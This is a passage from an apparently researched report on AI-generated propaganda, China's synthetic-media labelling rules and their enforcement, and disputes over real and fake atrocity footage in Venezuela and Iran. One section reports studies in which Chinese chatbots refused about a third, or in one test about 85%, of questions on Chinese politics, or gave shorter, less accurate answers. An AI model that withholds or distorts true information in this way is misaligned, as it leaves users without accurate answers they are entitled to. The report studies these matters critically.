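Rodríguez was responding to a Washington Post report that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the killing of everyone on one of the boats. In December the military showed members of Congress a longer video of the 2 September attack. Two people familiar with the footage told Stewart (2025) that two of the men survived the first explosion and spent about an hour trying to turn over what was left of the boat, until the military fired three more munitions at it. The short clip that Trump posted had shown none of this. Cabello's complaint in September that the clip raised more questions than it answered was therefore reasonable, and the claim about AI only distracted from it.

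The clip also could not show who the men were or what they were carrying, and both governments seem to have described them inaccurately. Two relatives told Stars and Stripes that the men had been taking marijuana and cocaine to Trinidad but had nothing to do with Tren de Aragua. Cabello insisted that none of them was carrying drugs.

On 15 September, Trump posted a video of another strike with a section blurred, which made it impossible to confirm whether the footage had been manipulated, according to an editor's note in Reuters' *M007-EEUU TRUMP ATAQUE LANCHA DROGA* (2025). Airwars' *Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that the US strike campaign had killed more than 190 people by May 2026.

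### Actors instead of avatars

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Hours later Venezuela's Supreme Court installed his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president, according to Dib's written testimony to a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives.

The next month, fake newscasts praising Rodríguez began to appear in Venezuela as YouTube adverts. The newsreaders were people, even though AI presenters were by then far more convincing than Noah, the blond avatar of 2023. Cazadores de Fake News' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* reports that an agency hired more than 20 actors living in Argentina to play them. The group traced several of the network's websites to an Argentine political communications firm, QSocial, whose director denied involvement, but it could not establish who had paid.

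The operation seems to have used AI to write its articles. Its 30 websites published 11,391 articles in a month, often the same story rewritten for readers in different countries. A Brazilian version left the Spanish word for "barrels" untranslated. Cazadores de Fake News thinks a small team could not have produced so much by hand. This is flooding at very low cost, though the sites attracted little traffic. The videos had more than 47.5 million views, but many were unlisted and hardly anyone could have found them except through the adverts, so the view count probably reflects the advertising budget more than public interest.

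The choice of actors over avatars fits what Beacken and colleagues found in 93 interviews in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They concluded that local political, economic and social conditions affect how political elites adopt generative AI more than the technology's capabilities do. Elites mostly add generative AI to methods they already use, such as bots and cheapfakes, which are crude edits made without AI.

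Venezuela was not one of the six countries, but House of News follows the same pattern. The handful of avatar videos was a small addition to an existing pro-government messaging campaign. By 2023 the communications ministry was issuing a hashtag every morning, and the government was paying people to repeat it. El País describes bronze, silver and gold ranks for these tweeters, and weekly bonuses of $3 to $5. ProBox counted more than 10 million pro-government messages in a single week and attributed 96.5% of them to accounts that were automated or possibly automated.

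Interviews are a good way to learn why people chose a tool, but they can't show what effect it had. The comparison is also limited because much the same AI tools were available in all six countries, so differences between the countries were likely to come from something else. Better or cheaper tools could still change propaganda everywhere at once.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, turned to AI after a ban stopped it from flooding social media with political adverts. It relied heavily on emotional AI-generated content for the election of April 2026, according to EDMO. Fidesz still lost badly, and its main rival won 141 of the 199 seats. StopFake, a site that campaigns against Russian disinformation, says that voters saw through the lies. That may be true, but the result doesn't show whether the videos gained or lost Fidesz votes. If the ballot audits are right, Maduro also lost an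 election, but he stayed in power for another 17 months without persuading most voters.

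## China: the state as judge of what is synthetic

Venezuela's communications minister relied on an answer from Google's chatbot when he claimed a video was AI-made. Chinese officials have many more tools for backing such a claim. National rules require AI companies to label their output, and social media platforms must warn viewers about unlabelled files they suspect are synthetic. The police can detain people who post fakes. Most of the videos they pursue are probably fake, and democracies have labelling laws too, but hardly anyone in China can publicly challenge an official who misjudges a video or lies about it.

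### Who has to label what

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the legal term for using AI and similar technologies to generate or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. Companies that offer such tools must put a conspicuous label on output that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, and nobody may remove the label.

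Labels are only a small part of these provisions. Users must prove their real identity before publishing through a service. Companies must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and report illegal or "negative" material to the authorities. If someone uses a company's tools to spread false information, the company must also refute the rumour. The provisions forbid using the tools to make fake news or for illegal activities that harm "the image of the nation", a phrase that could cover much true information. Services with the capacity for "social mobilization" must register with the state, which fits King, Pan and Roberts's finding that Chinese censors worry most about collective action.

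A second set of rules, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), has been in force since 1 September 2025. In addition to the visible label, AI services must now add a hidden mark to the file's metadata. Users who post AI-made content must declare it, and platforms must check what users upload.

A compulsory technical standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets the details. The height of a video label must be at least 5% of the frame's shorter side, which is 54 pixels when that side is 1,080 pixels, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short long, short short", which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden mark contains the name of the company that generated the file and a unique number for the file.

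A company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must keep a log for at least six months. Because the company also has to verify its users' identities, the police could probably trace many unlabelled videos to whoever made them. Venezuelan journalists used the avatar El Pana to keep their faces off the screen. A Chinese group that used an avatar the same way, but made it with a domestic tool, would leave the company with a record of who had ordered the video.

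### Files that a platform suspects

The labelling measures tell platforms what to do with each kind of file, and the standard supplies a code for the metadata.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-made | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user says it is AI-made | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
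| Neither of these, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

A genuine video could easily end up in the last row. The measures don't specify how strong the "traces" must be, and in Myanmar ordinary compression was probably enough to make a detector give a wrong result. There is no code for a video that someone has checked and found genuine. The platform must also record its finding in the metadata, so the suspicion could remain attached to a genuine video when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

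Detectors still mistake genuine media for synthetic media. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a May 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which three of five leading detectors flagged some genuine news photographs as AI-made. One flagged 40% of the genuine images. Chinese platforms may use better software, but a platform that received a million genuine videos a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would still put warnings on 10,000 a day.

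Platforms also have a reason to treat doubtful content as synthetic. Regulators have punished them for missing labels, and an unnecessary label probably does them little harm. Talgatova cites a study of Russia in which private media companies disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages, even without explicit orders. A Chinese platform that is unsure about a video of a protest may well label it as synthetic or delete it.

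Someone whose genuine video receives a warning has some formal protection. The measures forbid anyone to fabricate a label maliciously or to harm other people's rights through improper labelling, but they don't set out a way to appeal when a platform suspects a video is synthetic. The 2022 provisions require AI companies to handle users' complaints and appeals, which leaves the decision with the company.

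Neither text has its own scale of fines. Both refer to other laws, under which the penalty depends mainly on how much harm the false information does. Spreading false information about a disaster can bring up to 10 days' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan, about $150, according to Global Times' *China’s cybersecurity police crack down on 10 online rumor cases* (2026). If the false information seriously disrupts social order, the sentence can be up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

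### The ordinary case for labels

People have good reasons to want AI-made content labelled. Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* lists deepfakes, fraud and academic dishonesty among the official reasons. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue complained publicly about an account that had copied her face and voice to sell goods. *“含AI生成”不是免罪牌 辟谣必须跑在骗局前面*, a commentary by 方 and 郑 (2026) published on a Hangzhou news site, reports that a friend's mother had believed the video and bought some of the goods.

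The European Union's AI Act also requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on their output, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. Some companies have similar rules. Google's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* tells video creators to declare realistic content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or shows a scene that never took place.

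A mistaken label is harder to contest in China than in Europe, though the labels themselves may look much alike. In Europe, a journalist whose genuine video is wrongly labelled synthetic can publish the original elsewhere, ask an independent expert to examine it, or sue. In China, the regulator that supervises labelling also supervises censorship, and other outlets answer to it too.

Labels also don't work very well against fraud. The video that impersonated Wu Yue carried a note saying it contained AI-generated content, but people were still taken in. State media have had to explain that such a note doesn't excuse using someone else's face, as in *大“申”说辟谣* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's website. Many fakes have no label, or one too small and pale to notice, according to 央视新闻's *这些科普短视频里的“专家”，可能是假的！* (2026), a state television report. If viewers come to expect labels, unlabelled fakes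 may become more convincing.

A bill to make labels on synthetic media compulsory reached Russia's parliament in November 2025. Russian officials had already rejected the video of Maria Zakharova without such a law, since they had the detector Zephyr. A labelling law can give such a verdict legal force, but a government that controls the main television channels can publicise the verdict without one.

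### What the authorities have punished

Enforcement became much more visible in 2026. In February the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, concluded investigations into several platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. In April it acted against the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut, and two other services. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names them. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) describes the penalties as inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, with further penalties for the individuals responsible.

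The regulator then began a four-month campaign against AI disinformation. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the campaign also targeted "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI material with muddled logic or harmful values, and checked whether AI models were properly registered.

The authorities removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. A later entry, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), reports totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps for a nationwide campaign. But that campaign also covered violent material and content that endangers children, so its totals are a poor measure of how many political claims the authorities suppressed.

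The cases the police publicise are more informative, and most involve people seeking attention or money. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a man who made a fake video of a famous glass-bottomed bridge collapsing as tourists fled. Another person invented a factory that made toxic artificial rice. Sixth Tone reports that two people each received 13 months in prison after their media company generated a video of a huge factory fire to attract traffic.

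Criminal cases still seem to be less common than short detentions. Hunan province convicted its first defendant in a criminal AI-rumour case in April 2026, according to *大反转！假的，确认系AI生成* (2026), an article by the state's rumour-refuting platform, 中国互联网联合辟谣平台. The defendant had made videos of a chemical plant accident and a jewellery robbery, and received six months for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Chinese courts have also used this broad offence against activists.

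Some of the fakes imitated government notices. During a typhoon in August 2026, a man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official safety notices, and someone in nearby Qingyuan made false announcements that schools and businesses were closing (Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026)). Any government would want to stop this, because people who have seen a forged evacuation notice may hesitate to follow a real one.

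Other fakes exaggerated something that had happened. In June a little plaster fell from the ceiling of a Shanghai metro station, and a woman from another province generated a video of much of the ceiling coming down. The police detained her, according to 930老友记's *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落* (2026), a post by a news account. In February, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed and killed five people. A video of the collapse then spread on Douyin, and Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact-check from the University of Hong Kong, found that it was probably AI-generated. A local television station had used the clip in a news segment and then deleted its post.

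Annie Lab made clear that the bridge really had collapsed. An official who wanted to hide an accident could announce only that the video was AI-made. The statement would be true, so it wouldn't count as the liar's dividend, but many people would conclude there had been no accident.

The police also punish rumours that have nothing to do with AI. After a mudslide hit the Gyirong border port in Tibet in August 2026, they penalised people for posts about the number of dead and missing. One user had reasoned that more than 1,000 people must have been swept away, because hundreds of workers were at the site as well as tourists. The police called this untrue, but the Global Times report on the cases doesn't give a correct figure. Officials had the power to decide what is false before generative AI, which has mostly given them more occasions to use it.

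A few of the cases are closer to politics. Jiang (2026) reports in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* that in June the regulator penalised accounts for AI-made stories about the armed forces, partly because the stories "damaged the military's image", which true stories could do just as much.

### Has genuine footage been treated as synthetic?

None of these published cases is known to involve genuine footage that officials called AI-made. This doesn't show that it never happens, because the police choose which cases to publicise, and a person detained for posting a "fake" has few ways to prove it was real.

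The Chinese authorities may seldom need to claim that a real protest video is fake, since they can delete it within hours. Such a denial is more useful when the video has already spread too widely to remove, or when it circulates abroad. Fake protest videos on foreign platforms can make these denials more believable. Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* describes AI-made videos of mass rallies in China that never took place, which spread on TikTok after the suspicious death of the actor Yu Menglong. Anyone who shares footage of a real protest now has to explain how it differs from these fakes.

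The police have also punished a man in Yangzhou for falsely claiming that a company's video of a drifting car was AI-generated. They publicised the case in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Calling a real video fake can therefore be an offence in China, at least when a private citizen does it to a company. The police would probably not bring the same case against a propaganda department.

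A case from Xinjiang shows how little officials may have to prove. In autumn 2026, videos spread of tourists at the Kanas nature reserve feeding a brown bear, which put its paws on someone's shoulders and then banged on a car. *大反转！确认系AI生成* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026) reports that the county's internet office announced the videos were AI-made after the scenic area's managers had checked. A wildlife worker there said that patrols, drones and infrared cameras had found no bears active near people.

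The videos may well have been fake, but neither official described any test of the footage or said who had made it. The managers also had an interest in the videos being fake, since the footage showed visitors feeding a protected animal in their park.

Officials had better evidence in other cases. One widely shared video showed a van taking a student to a prestigious university, with a number plate that matched the nickname for China's elite universities. Viewers noticed that a digit on the plate changed in the last two seconds, and the police found no such plate in the vehicle register. State television took videos of supposed policemen and monks to a government research institute, where a detector gave a 96% probability of AI. An expert there pointed to flawless faces and repeated gestures. Repeated gestures are weaker evidence than they seem, because viewers in Myanmar noticed repeated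 movements in a confession that was probably genuine.

State television also advised viewers to check suspicious videos by uploading them to the "AI content identification" function in the national anti-fraud app, which the police run. This is a sensible way to check an advert for vitamins, but few people would want to upload a video of police officers beating someone.

### Whether people believe the denial

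Haifeng Huang, who described propaganda as a show of strength, also tested official rebuttals of rumours in two survey experiments with Chinese internet users, published in 2017 as *A War of (Mis)Information*. Although there was little evidence for the rumours, they lowered people's trust in the government and support for the regime. The effect was much the same among people of different backgrounds and political views.

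Rebuttals generally made people less likely to believe the rumour, but often failed to restore their trust in the government. Trust recovered when the government backed its rebuttal with solid, vivid evidence, or when a public figure whom people saw as independent endorsed it. Huang thought that such rebuttals were rare in an authoritarian state, and that rumours would therefore gradually reduce public support for the state.

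People can stop believing a rumour and still trust the government less, possibly because a false story about a corrupt official reminds them of true ones. Someone can accept that this official didn't take the money and still think that plenty of others do.

An ordinary rebuttal may be enough for a government that only wants to stop a video from spreading. The threat of detention also discourages people from sharing a video they privately think is real. To win back trust, the government needs better evidence, which is less convincing when fakes are easy to make.

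In July 2026 a man photographed a park in the city of Meishan, Sichuan, and used AI to make it look flooded. Police officers went to the park and found the river calm, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026), a state television report. Footage of a dry park should be convincing evidence, but an official could also fake it with a phone and a one-sentence prompt.

Genuine footage of the park, like the video of the ailing leader in the model of belief, reassures people less if they think the government would readily fake it. Anyone in Meishan could walk to the park to check, but hardly anyone could reach a remote border port after a mudslide.

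Independent sources may therefore become more valuable as video becomes less so. Chinese state media seem to understand this. In May 2026, they publicised a finding by the French news agency AFP that a video said to show the government demolishing a Tibetan temple was AI-generated (Global Times' *AFP Fact Check debunks AI video clip* (2026)). AFP is much more persuasive than a Chinese ministry. But state media can choose which of AFP's findings to repeat, and readers who notice this may come to trust the repeated findings less.

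方 and 郑 argue in their commentary on Wu Yue that each fake and each hasty rebuttal reduces people's trust in images. Elderly people whose families teach them to doubt every celebrity advert may also come to doubt genuine public announcements. The commentary is about shopping and doesn't mention politics, but a government that communicates largely through video has more to lose from this distrust than an actress does.

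### Chatbots that might answer

Besides producing fake videos, generative AI creates a problem for censors when a chatbot gives people true information that the state has banned. Ben Dubow thought the technology threatened autocracies for this reason. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. The Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies, research institutes and others that use the technology without offering it to the public there.

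Tests of Chinese models suggest that the companies have taken political limits seriously. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

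In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, found a much higher refusal rate of about 85% for DeepSeek's R1. It wrote its 1,360 prompts specifically to cover subjects sensitive in China, so the two figures aren't really comparable. Both figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

When a chatbot refuses to discuss a topic, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the refusal draws attention to that topic, as other visible censorship does. A short, bland answer that leaves out the massacre is probably more effective for the censor, since a user who doesn't already know about it has no reason to look further.

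The state can also punish users for what a chatbot produces. Jiang (2026) reports in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* that in June 2026 police in Sichuan penalised a woman who had posted a news story written by Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. The story was false, but the case also gives people a reason to be careful about repeating anything surprising a chatbot tells them.

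In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship may also make the state's own AI less useful. AI models learn from what people write. Censors delete some of that writing, and fear stops people from writing much of what they think, so the text that remains is a poor record of citizens' views. A government that wants to use AI to detect discontent has removed many of the examples the AI would need.

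Yang and Roberts had earlier compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopaedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software represented each word according to the words that appeared near it. Words such as "democracy" had more negative associations in the version trained on Baidu Baike, and programs built on the two versions classified the same news headlines differently.

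Companies can fill some of the gaps with text from freer countries, but this brings in the facts and opinions that the censors wanted to keep out, so the companies then have to train the model not to repeat them. Chinese writers also worry about unwelcome material getting in. 数字经济 (2026), a publication on the digital economy, lists "data poisoning" and ideological infiltration among the risks of generative AI, and warns that false information may end up in the training data of later models.

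In his CEPA article, Dubow also expected China's rules to hold back its progress in AI. Chinese companies have still built very capable models, so missing political data doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle to writing code or solving mathematical problems. It probably matters more when officials want to learn about their own country, because they can't learn from foreign text what people in a Chinese town have been afraid to write. Even official records have gaps. Talgatova cites research on criminal cases that had been selectively deleted from China's public database of court decisions. A model trained on that database would have the same gaps, and an official who used the model to study crime might never notice them.

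## Iran, 2025–2026: real evidence and generated images in a crackdown and a war

The Chinese authorities can usually delete a protest video before anyone argues about whether it is real. Iran's government also censors the internet, but in a crisis it disconnects almost the whole country. It did this during a war with Israel in June 2025, a crackdown on protesters in January 2026, and a second war, with the United States and Israel, that began on 28 February. Some genuine footage got out each time, and people called some of it fake. Many of them supported the government, but others were among its fiercest opponents.

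Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from Mahsa Alimardani, who studies Iran for WITNESS, and her co-authors. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that denial used to work best for governments that could cut networks and seize footage, and that AI has made it available to anyone with a social media account. It also argues that a fake can be useful even if fact-checkers expose it, because it creates "an interval of doubt" during which people make up their minds.

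### June 2025: misjudging the danger

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and by 18 June the Iranian government had cut off most of the country's internet. When some connections returned on 21 June, a man in Tehran's Sattar Khan neighbourhood told WITNESS on WhatsApp that "Israel has nothing to do with us". He said a bomb meant for a paramilitary post had hit the house next to it, but nobody had been home. He thought Iran's clerics were more likely to kill him than Israel was.

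He was wrong about the danger. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family in the same neighbourhood days before. By 25 June, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) estimated that at least 417 civilians had died across Iran.

According to Alimardani and Rigot, some Iranians assumed that the government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths until they saw the damage themselves. This fits a little awkwardly with the 2025 article, which describes state news playing down the bombing and encouraging people to carry on as usual. Perhaps the state did both, denouncing Israel for killing civilians while insisting that its attacks were failing. Someone who disbelieved the reports of deaths and couldn't check whether the attacks were failing would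 have felt safer than they were. Neither article cites a survey, so they don't show how common this disbelief was.

These doubts helped Israel, which wanted Iranians to think it was hitting only the regime. On 23 June its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second clip of an explosion neatly blowing open the gates of Evin, the Tehran prison that holds many dissidents. Israel had bombed Evin, but the clip was probably AI-generated. DW matched its gates to an old photograph and found that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD had featured or referred to the clip before deleting it. The real attack killed people near the prison and caused casualties among visiting relatives. By the time the man in Sattar Khan sent WITNESS a genuine video of the smoke, he no longer knew what to believe.

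AI doesn't explain his earlier mistake well, because he had described Israel as harmless two days before Saar posted the clip. The blackout and his hatred of the clerics are enough to explain it. Alimardani and Rigot report that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real ones. Israel's real evacuation warnings were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night, so people had good reason to question them. But the article doesn't identify anyone who ignored a real warning because of a fake one.

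Experts never settled whether one video from that war was authentic. On 15 June state media circulated a recording of a security camera's screen that seemed to show a strike on a street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Some detectors and specialists working with WITNESS found signs of AI, while BBC Verify and the forensic specialist Hany Farid found nothing conclusive. Other evidence confirmed that Israel had hit the street and killed civilians there, but a viewer who heard only that the video was fake could easily have concluded that there had been no strike.

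### January 2026: what officials said about the videos

Protests over Iran's economy began in Tehran at the end of December 2025. On 28 December, someone in a tall building filmed a man sitting in the road in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) compares him to the man who blocked a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989.

The picture was blurry because the camera was far away. Someone took a screenshot and sharpened it with an AI tool, which merged two officers into one. Alimardani told On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses* that Israel's Persian-language account then shared the altered picture, which helped people dismiss the whole scene as an Israeli conspiracy. That claim was dangerous for protesters in prison, because interrogators were forcing them to confess to working for Israel.

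An Israeli Foreign Ministry account similarly shared an altered still from a real video of protesters in the city of Hamadan. The video showed them standing in front of a water cannon, but in the altered still the cannon was spraying them directly, according to Misbar (2026). The real scene already showed the protesters' courage, and the alteration gave the Iranian government a false image to cite.

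On 2 January, Ahmad Alamolhoda, the supreme leader's representative in Razavi Khorasan province, alleged that AI had produced both the protest videos and the slogans in them, according to Iran International's *Khamenei’s representative says protest videos and chants are AI-made* (2026). As a general claim this was false, so it fits the strict definition of the liar's dividend if anyone believed him.

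The worst violence came a week later. On 8 January the government shut down the internet, and that day and the next its forces carried out what Human Rights Watch (2026) calls "countrywide massacres". Officials then relied mainly on a different explanation, that rioters and foreign agents were to blame. ISD's *Axis of amplification* (2026) examined nearly 800 English-language posts from accounts linked to the Iranian state between 28 December and 17 January. The posts used the word "riots" about six times as often as "protests" and blamed American and Israeli agents for the violence. The judiciary's spokesman called a report of 12,000 deaths "completely false" but added that, whatever the number, the people who had incited the unrest were responsible (Iran International's *Iran denies report of 12,000 deaths in protest crackdown*).

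On 21 January the authorities announced that 3,117 people had died, which made it hard to claim that the bodies in the videos were computer-generated. By blaming foreign agents, they could admit the deaths and still deny responsibility. Venezuela's government likewise eventually found it more useful to accuse Washington of murder than to call the strike video fake.

The official toll was probably far too low. By the time it was announced, the Oslo-based group Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that HRANA's count of verified deaths rose from 2,615 in mid-January to more than 6,700 in April, with another 11,744 cases still under investigation. Estimates that don't depend on identifying each victim are much higher. A British government bulletin, *IRN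 Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives a range of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, and Alimardani told On the Media that press reports based on hospital records put the toll at 30,000.

### The morgue at Kahrizak

The claim that footage of the massacres was AI-made seems to have come mostly from the government's supporters, many of them abroad. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how they called videos old, fake or AI-generated and demanded impossible standards of proof for every killing, while accepting official denials without question.

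The best-documented dispute of this kind was about a morgue at Kahrizak, in Tehran province. A video of bodies there appeared on 10 January, and more followed the next day through Vahid Online, an anonymous account that publishes footage Iranians send in (EBU Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak*). Within about five days, EBU Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* had confirmed three clips showing at least 40 bodies. Other footage showed a screen for families looking for relatives, which indicated that hundreds of bodies had arrived since 8 January.

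Later, a widely shared image of hundreds of bodies piled up in the morgue turned out to be AI-generated. Government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman mourning in the morgue's courtyard. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) explains how journalists worked out where she had been standing. They matched a brown and beige wall behind her to two verified videos, and a white building in the background to a satellite image. This was much better evidence than a detector score, because a forger would have had to reproduce the layout of a courtyard that several other people had filmed. But France 24 published its findings around the end of February, more than six weeks after the killings.

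### The graves at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the second war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern port of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

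The photograph was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot write that later verification confirmed this, but they don't say who did the work, how or when. Tuquero (2026) had already described it as real in a PolitiFact article on 23 March. People had good reason to doubt it, because the government asking them to believe these children had died had killed thousands of protesters seven weeks earlier and lied about who was responsible. But declaring the photograph AI-generated went further than doubting it, and helped anyone who wanted to play down what the American strike had done.

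The Iranian government had also made its own evidence less believable. On the day of the strike, its embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the school. Alimardani told Tuquero that exposing such fakes "provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred". In the model of the ailing leader, a reputation for faking likewise makes a government's genuine videos less convincing. Someone also made a fake picture of the girls' funeral, which Dawn debunked.

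Other doubters made claims that didn't involve AI. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes Persian-language users who played down civilian deaths by claiming that the Islamic Republic had hired "crisis actors". Russians had made a similar claim about the dead in Bucha.

### Fake forensics

Some of the accusations came with what looked like scientific evidence. On 1 March Erfan Kouchari, a photographer for a state-affiliated news agency, photographed the victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A self-described visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs on X, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the pictures were very likely all AI-generated.

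In image forensics, a heatmap colours the areas where software has found something irregular. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) cites two specialists who said that the heatmaps it discusses didn't look like real ones. One noticed that the colour scale had an unexplained third label, "Map", alongside "Low" and "High", and thought that the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

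Kouchari published his original photographs beside the edited versions, adding that he knew this would not convince his accusers. He later deleted the post. The best evidence in his favour came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position. But both men were shooting for the same picture service, so anyone who thought the state had staged or faked one set could suspect the other too. Matching pictures from a foreign photographer would have been more persuasive.

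On 9 March an X account calling itself a research institute challenged the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran, taken after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would succeed his father as supreme leader. The account posted an "error level analysis", a method for finding parts of an image that have been compressed differently from the rest. But it had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and screenshots add their own compression effects. The thread had more than 600,000 views, and the newspaper's rebuttal reached far fewer people.

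This resembles the pseudo fact-checking of War on Fakes in Russia, except that no state appears to have been behind it and the conclusion suited people who disliked the government. It also takes very little work, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a verdict and overlay colours on a photograph, whereas a Telegram channel needs writers.

### Leaders nobody could see

An attack on the first day of the war killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. A picture of rescue workers with his body spread the next day, but a check for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google adds to images made or edited with its AI, showed that it was fake (Lead Stories' *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers* (2026)). His son and successor, Mojtaba, made no public appearance after his appointment. A photograph of him published by Iranian media also contained a SynthID watermark, according to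 Deccan Herald's *Did Iran use AI on 'unseen' Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's photo?*. The discovery added to existing speculation about his condition.

A watermark of this kind shows that someone used Google's AI on a picture, but the person in it may still be real. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a sharp photograph from Kuwait, also with a SynthID watermark, of an airman with only four fingers on each hand. AFP fact-checkers found an earlier, blurry version that appeared genuine, and a video and satellite imagery confirmed the scene. Iran's photograph of Mojtaba Khamenei may likewise have been a real picture, old or recent, that somebody enhanced. His health would still be uncertain, as Ali Bongo's was.

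Iranians had other reasons to distrust official images. During the June war, state television had shown an AI-generated image of a downed Israeli fighter jet. After the January protests, people who suspected that a video exaggerated the size of a pro-government rally asked Grok, the chatbot on X, which replied that the video showed "signs of editing" (The New Region). They seem to have trusted Grok more than their government, although it was not a reliable way to check the video.

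Nobody appears to have surveyed Iranians about Mojtaba Khamenei's photograph, and most of them couldn't have joined the argument about it online. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also released a "proof of life" video in March 2026, but he had an easier task because independent journalists in Israel could report on whether he was alive.

### April 2026: a fake picture of a real crime

On 9 April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist in the United States, posted a picture that he said showed blood-soaked Tehran streets after the January massacres. Within hours, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify pointed out that the Persian shop signs were nonsense and that the bodies had anatomical errors. Yakoby deleted the post, but other people shared the picture thousands of times. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* cites an expert who found that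 a broom blended into a hose and that the lines of the street didn't meet where they should.

The picture showed something that really had happened. A woman in Tehran, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla, watched cleaning crews wash protesters' blood from the streets of her neighbourhood. There were too many security forces around for her to take a photograph, and guards at checkpoints were searching phones and detaining anyone with protest footage. People in Shiraz did photograph blood on the pavement, but they pointed their phones at the ground to avoid being noticed. Their pictures show nothing else, while a forger safely abroad could produce a much more dramatic image.

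Alimardani and Rigot say that Yakoby's picture gave the government what it needed, an exposed fake that made all documentation of the massacres look suspect. That is plausible, but they don't cite an official who used the picture this way. Two other cases from that spring are better documented. In the first, the exile broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners on their way to a military base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary correctly called the video a fabrication and used it to dismiss other reports about the treatment of prisoners.

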